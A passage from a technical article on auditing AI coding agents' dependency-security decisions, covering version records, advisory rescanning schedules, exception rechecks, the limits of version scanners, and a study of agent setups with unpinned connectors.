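Recording the exact version lets a program repeat the query, which a range such as `requests>=2.32` would not. Recording the source shows which database returned nothing, so someone can try another. Recording the time shows whether an advisory was already published when the agent checked. If it was, the check missed it and needs repair. If the advisory was published later, the decision was right when the agent made it.

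A scanner can use these records to query every stored version again on a schedule, or to compare each new advisory with the stored versions as soon as it appears. A new advisory goes unnoticed for an average of 15 days with a monthly schedule and half a day with a daily one. Attackers were exploiting React2Shell within hours, so checking each advisory as it appears is better for flaws like that. The scheduled queries are still worth running because they catch records that the database added late or corrected.

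The scan has to cover the versions that are running, because a server may still run last year's build after the project's main branch contains the fixed release. Exceptions also need rechecking, because they depend on the project's code as well as the advisory. A team could correctly ignore the temporary-file flaw today, but a developer or agent could add a call to extract_zipped_paths() next week. The record of an exception should therefore identify the version of the code the team reviewed.

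### Decisions without a version number

All these checks work by matching a name and version, so they can't detect bad advice. If an agent had recommended the signature method HAWK after its withdrawal, no package scanner would have flagged it. A team can write a rule that searches code for a broken algorithm, but a person first has to learn that the algorithm is broken.

A program can check part of an agent's triage by comparing the list of open vulnerabilities with CISA's KEV list every day and recalculating the deadlines. It can't determine how much an attack on a particular server would harm the organisation, and it won't detect that the agent has misread an advisory.

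Even when software has versions, a scanner may have no version number to check. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined 2,660 setups for coding agents and found that 409 (15.4%) either loaded a connector to an outside service without pinning its version or gave broad advance permission to run commands. An unpinned connector can change between sessions, so scanning the configuration file doesn't reveal which release the agent is running. The project's manifest usually doesn't list the connector.
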